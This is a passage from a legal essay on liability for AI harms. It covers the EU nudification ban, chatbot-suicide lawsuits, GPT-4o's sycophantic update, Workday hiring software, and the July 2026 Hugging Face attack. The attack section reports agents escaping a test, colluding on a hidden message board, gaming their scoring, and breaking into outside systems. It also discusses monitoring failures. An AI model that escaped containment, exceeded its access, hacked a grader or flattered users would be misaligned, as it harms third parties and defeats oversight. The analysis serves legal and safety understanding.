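Who is responsible will depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification", and the regulation doesn't define "significant". If someone has to retrain an open model before it will make the prohibited images, responsibility may pass from the original provider to whoever releases the retrained version. Computing power would be a poor measure of significance, since a tiny amount of fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

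Deployers break the rules only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so a firm that produces such an image by accident does not break them. It may keep using the system for lawful work even if the provider should have installed better safeguards.

Heinz and Batista Cabanas write that the ban also applies to users who create such images. This is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as most people who prompted Grok must have done. Criminal law can still apply to them, and an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making and sharing such images from 2027. The AI Act itself puts the main burden on the company. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here." X's statement in January had put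 the main burden on users.

### A fault nobody foresaw

The new rule is easy to apply to the Grok case because the harm was so predictable. Suppose instead that a software firm sells clothes shops an app that shows customers how they would look in a new outfit. The firm tests it on hundreds of garments and blocks obvious misuse. Months later, a shop starts selling a top made of an unusual mesh, and the app generates realistic nude images of customers who use it to try on the top. The customers had agreed only to see themselves wearing it.

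The firm did not intend this, but the fault is reproducible, since it appears whenever someone picks that top. The case therefore depends on whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable. As in the English cases about burns, the answer may change with how broadly the regulator describes the harm. Any firm whose app redraws people's clothes could foresee that it might sometimes leave them partly undressed, though nobody could have foreseen the specific problem with the mesh.

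The wording favours the broad description, because the test is whether the system's design and capabilities made the prohibited material foreseeable, not the particular way it came about. If a regulator accepted the narrow description anyway, the firm would not have broken the ban by releasing the app. The first customers whom the app showed naked would have to rely on other law, such as their country's privacy rules.

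### After the first report

Once a customer complains, the firm knows about the fault and can no longer call it unforeseeable. The firm could still argue that a release that was lawful months ago can't become unlawful now, because the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available for the first time. A regulator would more likely conclude that the provider has to keep correcting the system for as long as it offers it. Otherwise the words about correcting reported misuse would have almost no effect, since people can hardly report misuse of a product that isn't out yet.

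Another difficulty is that Article 5 mentions correcting only misuse, and a customer who tries on a top isn't misusing anything. Recital 12 also refers to correcting the outcome itself "where necessary", which would cover the mesh, but a recital helps to interpret a duty and cannot create one.

If the duty continues, it makes a provider that controls its system close to a risk owner in ISO's sense. The provider has the authority to change the feature or switch it off, and it is accountable, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the ban had applied in January 2026, xAI would have had to correct Grok in response to reports of images within the ban's scope, and a warning to users would not have been enough.

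The provider can act on a report only if it gets one. In the clothes example, customers would complain to the shop, which is a deployer, and the ban does not oblige the shop to pass the complaint on. A person whose photograph somebody else has manipulated may never see the result. Recital 12 says only that safeguards "could include" reporting mechanisms. Providers can look for faults themselves, but testing whether a system produces child sexual abuse material may be a crime. The regulation leaves room for legitimate testing where national law provides a defence.

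The software firm may also be unable to fix the fault it has to correct. If it bought the model from another company, it can filter the pictures or remove the top from the app, but only the model company can retrain the model. Heinz and Batista Cabanas say the ban makes developers of large models directly responsible. However, the text prohibits AI systems, so it clearly covers xAI, which offers Grok as a finished product, but it less clearly covers a company that only supplies a model.

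Enforcement has been uneven. In June, only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, and Soares reported that even these had limited powers until national laws were in place. According to Berdaï, Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had already passed laws allowing them to enforce the ban, while Luxembourg's authority could not yet enforce the AI Act. Just after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

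The Commission can act on Grok on X without waiting for national parliaments, because the regulation gives its AI Office power over AI systems embedded in very large platforms. But recital 32 makes the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. The AI Office would therefore start with X's risk reports, and X has not yet published one that assesses Grok. The office can investigate further, but it may use information from a DSA investigation only if the company agrees.

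## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: Character.AI, Google and OpenAI

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the people an AI system has harmed. They usually have to sue for compensation, which means choosing a company and finding a legal rule that makes it liable. In the United States, several bereaved families have sued the makers of chatbots. One mother, Megan Garcia, also sued Google, which had allegedly supplied the technology behind the chatbot her son used, though another company had released it.

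### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of these characters. Garcia sued that October. Besides Google, the defendants included Character Technologies, which makes the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

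The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She alleged that the app did not check users' ages and that the company designed its chatbots to seem human, with stuttering and the dots that show someone is typing. Many of the chatbots, she alleged, insisted they were real people. Setzer's parents noticed he was withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

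Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google, where they developed the language model LaMDA. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that some employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two engineers left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. In 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired both founders.

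If this is accurate, people at Google had anticipated something close to this harm more than two years before it happened.

### What the judge decided

In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At this stage a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The allegations about Google, the app and the cause of Setzer's death had not yet been proved.

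Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies could have raised the argument again later.

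They also argued that Character.AI was a service. This matters because strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, applies only to products, and US courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Conway decided that the app was a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not where she complained about the ideas expressed in it. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because a chatbot's declaration of love is both content and a result of how the company trained and instructed the model. The distinction also has little legal authority behind it. One of the decisions Conway cited was a magistrate judge's recommendation that no judge had adopted before the parties ended the case.

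For the negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. Florida law normally requires people to prevent a suicide only if they have taken the person into their custody, but it also imposes a duty on those whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others, provided they are "in a position to control the risk". This control resembles the authority that ISO expects a risk owner to have. Conway found that the defendants had created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and could control it. That finding fits Character Technologies well, but Google had not released the app, and Conway did not explain in the ruling what Google could have changed in it.

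### When the maker of a part answers for the whole product

Garcia sued Google partly as a component supplier. Under US product liability law, a company that makes a part for someone else's product is liable if the part itself, such as a brake hose, is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it played a substantial role in designing that part into the finished product, and the combination is defective and causes harm.

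Otherwise the maker of a sound part is not liable. A firm that sells valves cannot check the design of every machine that contains one, and usually knows less about the machine than its builder does.

Courts have required a fairly high degree of participation. In a case that Conway cited, the court held that designing car seats together with the car maker Saturn was not enough by itself, since most components have to fit a particular product. In another, the court held that drug companies did not become component suppliers to the makers of generic copies just because the copies used the same labelling.

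Conway used the labelling case to explain that Google would not be liable if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, because Google would have supplied no component. But Garcia also alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway held that these allegations were enough to support a claim. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner.

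The argument about processors is weak by itself, because an electricity company also supplies something the app couldn't exist without, and nobody would call it a co-designer. The argument is more persuasive when combined with Garcia's allegation that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs.

A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the component ruling "historic", but it may help other plaintiffs less than that suggests. Character.AI was developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. Few companies that sell access to a model have ties like these with their customers.

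Garcia's other claim against Google was for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just carelessness in failing to find out. Conway thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. A supplier can't be liable in this way for a risk that none of its staff anticipated, but any research it does into its model's dangers may become evidence for a future plaintiff.

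### Why a general-purpose model is an awkward component

A court will often be unable to decide whether a general-purpose model is defective without considering what it is for. It is easy to tell when a brake hose has failed because it has one job, but a general-purpose model has many. A warm, human manner is useful when the model helps a novelist write dialogue and may be dangerous when it talks to a lonely teenager at night. Merging two similar messages, as the model did with a tenant's in the boiler case, would have helped someone with an overflowing inbox.

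The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the influential summary of US law that sets out the component rule, treats basic raw materials such as sand as things that cannot be defectively designed, only used for the wrong job. A model differs from sand because a company chose how to train it, though the company would probably like judges to treat the two alike. Some faults, such as recommending poison after fine-tuning on insecure code, would be faults in almost any product built on the model.

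The rule on participation, which concerns who helped to design the product, is no easier to apply. A model company with thousands of customers may never see the products they build. But if it sells API access, it keeps running the component for the whole life of those products and can change it overnight, unlike a seat maker, which does not replace the seats in cars already on the road. It is unclear whether hosting and updating a model would count as helping to design the product.

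In the boiler case, a model company that had sent engineers to help the software firm would therefore be more exposed than one that had sold access without asking how the model would be used. Unfortunately, this discourages model companies from sending engineers, who might have noticed the problem. The EU's AI Act instead requires suppliers to help customers who build high-risk systems, and the EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers component makers.

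### How the case ended

In January 2026 the parties agreed "in principle" to settle, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

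No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective, whether Google had supplied a component or whether either had caused Setzer's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can find it persuasive, but a federal trial court's ruling does not bind them, and the Florida Supreme Court has the last word on Florida law. The companies did not announce the settlement terms, so outsiders don't know how much of the cost Google bore.

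### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In Garcia's case, one company allegedly contributed the model and another released the app. OpenAI both develops GPT-4o and runs ChatGPT, so when an update made the model too agreeable in April 2025, the cause lay entirely within one company.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

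OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), released three days later, gave a fuller and less flattering account.

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them in several ways, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

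Before launch, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. A few ChatGPT users tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also included questions about suicide and health. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that it felt slightly off.

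OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the pre-release checks. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, the company went with the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

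People at OpenAI had anticipated the risk, but apparently nobody had the job of checking for it before a launch. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so it is impossible to tell who made the decision or whether any executive owned this risk. The testers came closest to catching the problem, but they could not stop the release.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

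### What businesses could see or refuse

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. A business whose staff used ChatGPT to draft advice to customers would have had to notice the change itself, and could not have kept the old version. In a forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple log of changes and a way to defer or decline updates.

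Software firms that build on OpenAI's API have more control. OpenAI offers dated versions of many of its models, and a firm that specifies one in its code keeps that version until OpenAI retires it. If the firm specifies only the model's general name, OpenAI can switch the firm to a newer version. The April update changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a product that used a dated API version would not have become more flattering that weekend.

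A small software firm that stays on one model version keeps any faults in it, and may look careless if it ignores a correction. Staying also only postpones the problem, because the firm has to move to another version and test it when OpenAI retires the old one. The firm could check for sycophancy by seeing whether the model praises a terrible business plan. But OpenAI, with far more money and staff, had not put such a test into its own launch process, and the firm is unlikely to have thought of one first.

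After the episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT, describe known limitations and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour. These commitments would help businesses anticipate updates, but they give no one outside OpenAI a right to refuse them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed.

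That November, OpenAI answered the claim by denying that it had caused his death and blaming, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms prohibited anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still help with a plan. But it is awkward for OpenAI to rely on its terms of use while calling the use unforeseeable, because a company that forbids something has presumably thought of it. OpenAI's better argument is that the rule was a reasonable precaution, though that depends partly on how it enforced the rule. The House of Lords faced a similar issue in the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp.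 The workmen had not invited him to play with the lamp, but they could have expected that a child might.

These remain allegations and defences. When Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and described Raine's death, he still cited the parents' claim rather than a court finding.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Nine are also against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state wants damages, civil penalties and permanent restrictions on how OpenAI operates in Florida.

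The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes", as evidence that the company knew of the dangers. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, and cut safety testing from months to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state also quotes his remark in a TED interview that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it "while the stakes are relatively low".

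The state gives no source for the one-week figure and takes much of its other evidence from press reports. It also relies on Altman's old warnings that AI might end the world, which do little to show that he expected a chatbot to help a teenager plan his death. The 2023 report is more damaging, because OpenAI wrote it and the harm it describes is closer to what allegedly happened.

Florida may be able to collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation even if nobody at OpenAI realised that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. State law treats a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" this.

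Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to keep people talking, while OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of several changes. The difference matters for ownership because somebody must have approved a deliberate feature, whereas a side effect may have had no owner.

In its account of GPT-4o, the state lists Raine among the people who used the model "to devastating effect", and in the same sentence quotes OpenAI's admission that responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that admission about the April update. By the state's own account, Raine died on the day of Altman's TED interview, which was online by 15 April, at least nine days before the rollout began, so the update did not cause his death. It also cannot explain the shooting at Florida State University, another event in the complaint, which took place on 17 April according to the attorney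 general's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may also have been too agreeable, but the state would have to prove that separately.

### OpenAI's defences and the state of the case

OpenAI has set out its position on the shooting in three private lawsuits. The gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns and when the student union was busiest. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues it is not liable for someone's criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, but one victim's widow told the court that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

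OpenAI's argument about crime is stronger than its argument about misuse in Raine's case. An adult who decides to shoot people is more obviously responsible for the result than a distressed teenager is, and the gunman could have found the student union's opening hours elsewhere. The families would presumably answer that ChatGPT, unlike a website listing opening hours, had access to the whole conversation. *Garcia* helps the families argue that a chatbot is a product, but a judge in another district is free to disagree.

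The state's own case has so far mostly been about which court should hear it. By July, OpenAI had moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September, a federal judge returned it to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). That ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

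Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Unlike damages, which would make OpenAI pay for past harm, such an injunction would give outsiders some control over risks that no one has found yet. There seems to have been no ruling on the request by early December. California has since sued OpenAI as well, over the attack on Hugging Face.

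### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and none of them hired him. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal trial court in California, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday's software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged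 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Unlike Garcia's case against Google, which depended on what Google had put into the product, Mobley's depends on what work employers had handed over to Workday. He therefore does not need to show that Workday helped to build anything defective. He may not need to show that anyone anticipated the problem, because US employment law can prohibit a selection method that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. The employers also remain liable for their own hiring, much as Air Canada was held liable for its website's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

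This would help some applicants to the hotel group whose AI assistant preferred CVs written with the same model, if the group were in the United States and the preference disadvantaged, say, older people. But it might not help them against the vendor. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer can use in hiring without handing over any decision. The vendor could argue that its assistant was closer to a spreadsheet because the hotel group wrote the ranking instructions itself. The model company would have an even better argument because it did not know that anyone was hiring receptionists. Lin, like Conway, is also only one trial judge, and another court could reject the agency theory altogether.

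## The attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

The teenagers in the chatbot suits had used the products that allegedly harmed them, and Derek Mobley had at least applied for jobs through Workday's software. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, was not a customer for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage to it in July 2026. OpenAI had not released the model. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the test that led to the attack, did not know about it and had no way to stop it.

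### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It runs such tests before release to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it switches some safeguards off because testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to attack anything. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and its agents escaped from a test, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released".

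The test used thousands of agents, each working on its own task. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

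Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes analysing more than 17,000 recorded events and advises users to replace their access credentials. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

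### The warnings OpenAI had

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. By 5 July, agents had taken control of an internal service that the tests relied on. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

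The leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant the message board was. In the boiler case, the information that made up the warning was split between two companies. Here it was split within OpenAI, which has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, probably nobody was sure who should make that decision.

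METR's investigation can't settle that, because it did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, also differ slightly. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post that they "should have", wording that lawyers suing the company will presumably quote.

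### What California wants

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. It also relies on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conditions that harm the community at large, such as a polluted river.

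California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its testing was secure. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in its technical report, OpenAI describes noticing suspicious activity itself on 19 July and then contacting Hugging Face.

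The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint alleges attacks on other outside targets, including foreign government databases of health information, but some of the 80 incidents may have been minor breaches of the rules inside OpenAI's own network. Outsiders can't tell how many were minor without the details, which the state says OpenAI refused to provide.

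*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to prohibit the unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, about half the value of the computing credits METR estimates it used to investigate the attack. If the court instead counted, for instance, the number of people OpenAI misled, the total could be far larger.

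An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. California also wants "abatement", an order requiring whoever created a nuisance to remove it. Like the injunction Florida has requested, these orders could cover risks that are still unknown, but the judge would depend on OpenAI to find them.

Hugging Face might still get nothing from the case. California courts generally limit restitution under the Unfair Competition Law to money or property the defendant obtained through the unfair practice, and OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on repairs. California objects to making outsiders "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, but Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover that cost.

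Federal law against hacking may not help much either. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the possibility that a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for what its agents do. But the Act requires intent, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. A private plaintiff would more likely sue for negligence, which requires showing that the harm was foreseeable.

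### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when the company first admitted responsibility, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). Both could be right, as in the manhole case, where the explosion surprised the experts but the burns were still foreseeable.

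Some of the evidence against OpenAI is weaker than it looks. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, cites a May 2026 paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, about ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 of the hidden pieces of data that prove a break-in, but 90 did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. The blogger concludes that OpenAI itself said an attack like this could happen. However, finding an unplanned way to do an assigned task is quite different from attacking a company unconnected to that task.

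What OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July is much better evidence. They learned that agents in these tests had reached the internet, and later that agents had taken control of an internal service. In May, agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, though it isn't clear that anybody at OpenAI noticed at the time. OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks as systemic risks.

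OpenAI can reply that the agents escaped through previously unknown security flaws, which may make the exact route unforeseeable. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had more reason than most companies to expect them to find one in the test environment. If the court asks only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, OpenAI will struggle to argue that, after 5 July, it could not have expected agents to escape and misuse someone else's computers.

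Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a company can't cite an agent's unpredictability to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Taken literally, this would make nearly everything an agent does foreseeable, and the foreseeability test would no longer protect anyone from liability for freak accidents.

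Knowing about a class of behaviour should count for more when it points to a precaution. A company that knows only that AI agents are unpredictable can do little except not use them, but one that knows agents in a particular test keep getting onto the internet has a reason to stop the test or watch it more closely. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

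### A problem that every laboratory has

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". There is good evidence that other labs share the problem. Cohen and colleagues report Anthropic's disclosure in the summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

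This reply weakens OpenAI's position on foreseeability, since a reasonable laboratory would expect a problem that every laboratory has identified. But Anthropic made its disclosure after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have taken it as a warning. The disclosure will be stronger evidence against the next company whose agents escape.

The reply could help OpenAI on the separate question of whether it took reasonable care. If no laboratory knows how to contain these models reliably, a court may hesitate to blame one of them for failing. But US courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though tug companies did not generally supply them. OpenAI's position is weaker than the tug owners' in one respect, because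 it had a suitable monitor and did not use it on this test. Comparing OpenAI with other laboratories also doesn't answer the allegation that it misled the public about its own safeguards.

### What AB 316 rules out

OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". This may be accurate, but it is no longer a defence by itself in California. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

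The law doesn't affect other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", as the legislature clarified in amendments in September 2025. AB 316 may have changed little in practice. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), its supporters told the governor that even its opponents agreed with the principle.

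If the boiler case had happened in California, the model company, the software firm and the landlord could not have blamed the assistant for closing the complaint by itself. Each could still have blamed the other two, and AB 316 does not determine how to divide the damages. It is also unclear whether a cloud host that only runs a model has "used" it.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, OpenAI could blame the company whose flawed software let the agents out, the people who left their credentials exposed online, and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, but it would still have to explain why it kept running the test.

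The foreseeability defence also allows part of the argument that AB 316 forbids. OpenAI cannot argue that the agents acted by themselves, but it can argue that it could not have expected them to act as they did. That argument gets stronger the more independently and strangely an AI behaves, so AB 316 helps victims least when the AI's behaviour was new to everyone.

The law's role in California's own suit is less certain. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, while the agents broke into Hugging Face. A judge could treat a public nuisance as harm to the people, but might not need to decide this if OpenAI does not argue in its defence that the agents acted autonomously.

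### The AI Act's exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory can therefore test an idea without first preparing the paperwork for a finished product.

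The research model that led the attack seems to fit the exemption in Article 2(8), since OpenAI was testing it internally and had not put it on the market. OpenAI needs only one exemption, so this would be enough even if the model does not fit Article 2(6). It may not, because a company that uses a prototype to develop better commercial models is arguably not using it solely for science.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI's test does not easily fit this definition, even though the agents reached Hugging Face, because OpenAI meant to run a simulation. This limit on Article 2(8) is therefore better suited to a company that deliberately tries out an unfinished product on the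 public than to one whose agents escape.

The exemption also ends when a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI could not use Article 2(8) to exclude later tests of it. Providers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's life, which in the European Commission's view begins with its main training run. A model's early testing can therefore become relevant once the company releases it. These duties may never apply to a model that stays in the laboratory, however capable it is.

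Even exempt testing must comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules. Those laws may help a victim afterwards, but they do not require a laboratory to name someone who can stop a dangerous test.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. A formal request under the Act carries the threat of a fine, but OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover incidents involving only unreleased research models.

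## The standard API contract and the insurance behind it

Unlike Hugging Face, a business that builds a product on another company's model has a contract with its supplier, though it often accepted the standard terms by clicking a button. Those terms largely determine whether the business can pass on the cost when the model harms someone else.

### What Air Canada could have recovered

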